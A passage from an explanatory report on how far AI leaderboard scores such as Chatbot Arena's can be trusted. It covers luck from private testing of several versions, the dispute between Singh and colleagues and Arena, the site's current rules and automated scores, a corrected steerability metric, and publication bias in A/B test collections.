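In the right-hand column, the model chosen through private testing is 11 points stronger than average, and luck adds another 11 points to its score. A competitor that submits a single model with a true strength of 1,215 has the better product, but its score will be 7 points lower on average.

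Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored between those two results. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the first two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but with margins like these, a vendor that publishes the higher of two scores would still gain about 6 points on average from noise. The 38-point gap between the other two versions is larger than noise would usually produce, so some of it is probably a real difference in how much voters liked them.

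The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site, argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job. Arena's simulation, which used identical versions, gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives about 14 points, so luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's result.

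The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive after release. If a score combines 1,000 votes from private testing with 3,000 new ones, about a quarter of the original luck remains, or about 3 points in the right-hand column of the table. New votes don't remove the advantage a vendor gains by tailoring a model to what voters like. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the site's statement that the Llama 4 version it had ranked was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the version Meta had released to the public.

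Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the site raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from similar prompts, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an LLM judge grades this benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the model's win rate in human votes would rise as much. Buyers who choose by ArenaHard could still end up with a model that is little better at other tasks.

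### The leaderboard's current rules

Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, lets any developer test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously if the site has capacity. Arena shares the results privately with the developer, who may withdraw a version before testing finishes. Only publicly available models can appear on the leaderboard, except for early releases that must become available within two weeks. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. If some of those votes date from before its release, its score is labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

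These rules deal with luck reasonably well, provided readers notice the label. They don't require a developer to reveal how many versions it tested or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues had asked for that disclosure, along with a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. Without that disclosure, a buyer who sees a new model at the top can't calculate how much to discount its score, so it is safer to wait for the label to disappear.

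Arena now also publishes an automated score on the day a model launches. A reward model trained on millions of past votes compares the new model's answers with those of other models, and human votes later update the result. For models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live votes. When two models' true scores differed by more than 10 points, the automated score put them in the right order over 90% of the time. When the difference was within 5 points, even the human votes couldn't separate the two models.

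The test covered more than 40 models that the reward model hadn't seen, so it is strong evidence that an automated score can reproduce a ranking by votes. But a reward model trained on votes also learns any preference voters have for flattery or length, so the result isn't evidence that the top model helps people most. Arena suggests using the score to shortlist models from a large pool, which would give developers a reason to train for whatever the score rewards.

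The site has also corrected scores that measured the wrong thing. One score for AI agents, steerability, counted how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes 2 mistakes and fixes 1, while another makes 20 and fixes 15. The second model scores higher, 75% to 50%, even though it leaves five mistakes unfixed and the first leaves only one. In September 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* acknowledged that models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and announced a version that also gives credit for getting things right the first time. In October, the site changed a similar score that had given no credit for using the command line without errors.

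### Which results become public

Counting known incidents would make scores look less reliable than they are, because failures like the GPT-4o update attract more attention than successes. A launch that goes as the scores predicted rarely gets a detailed public account, and neither does a bad update that a company held back because of its score. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its second account, but both of its accounts concern the one it withdrew.

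Collections of A/B tests have the opposite bias. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes attempts to predict the winners of website tests with an LLM judge. Published collections consist mostly of tests that the new page won, because teams build pages they expect to win and editors like to show successes. A judge that always picks the new page would be right about 75% to 85% of the time on these collections, but only 30% of the time at a company where 30 of every 100 changes help.

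To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers fixed their predictions and standards for success before seeing the results. Most of their findings were negative. One way of using the judge was not ruled out, but its test on new data was inconclusive. The support company can take the same precaution by recording the score's prediction before each A/B test and keeping every result, including results for changes it abandons.
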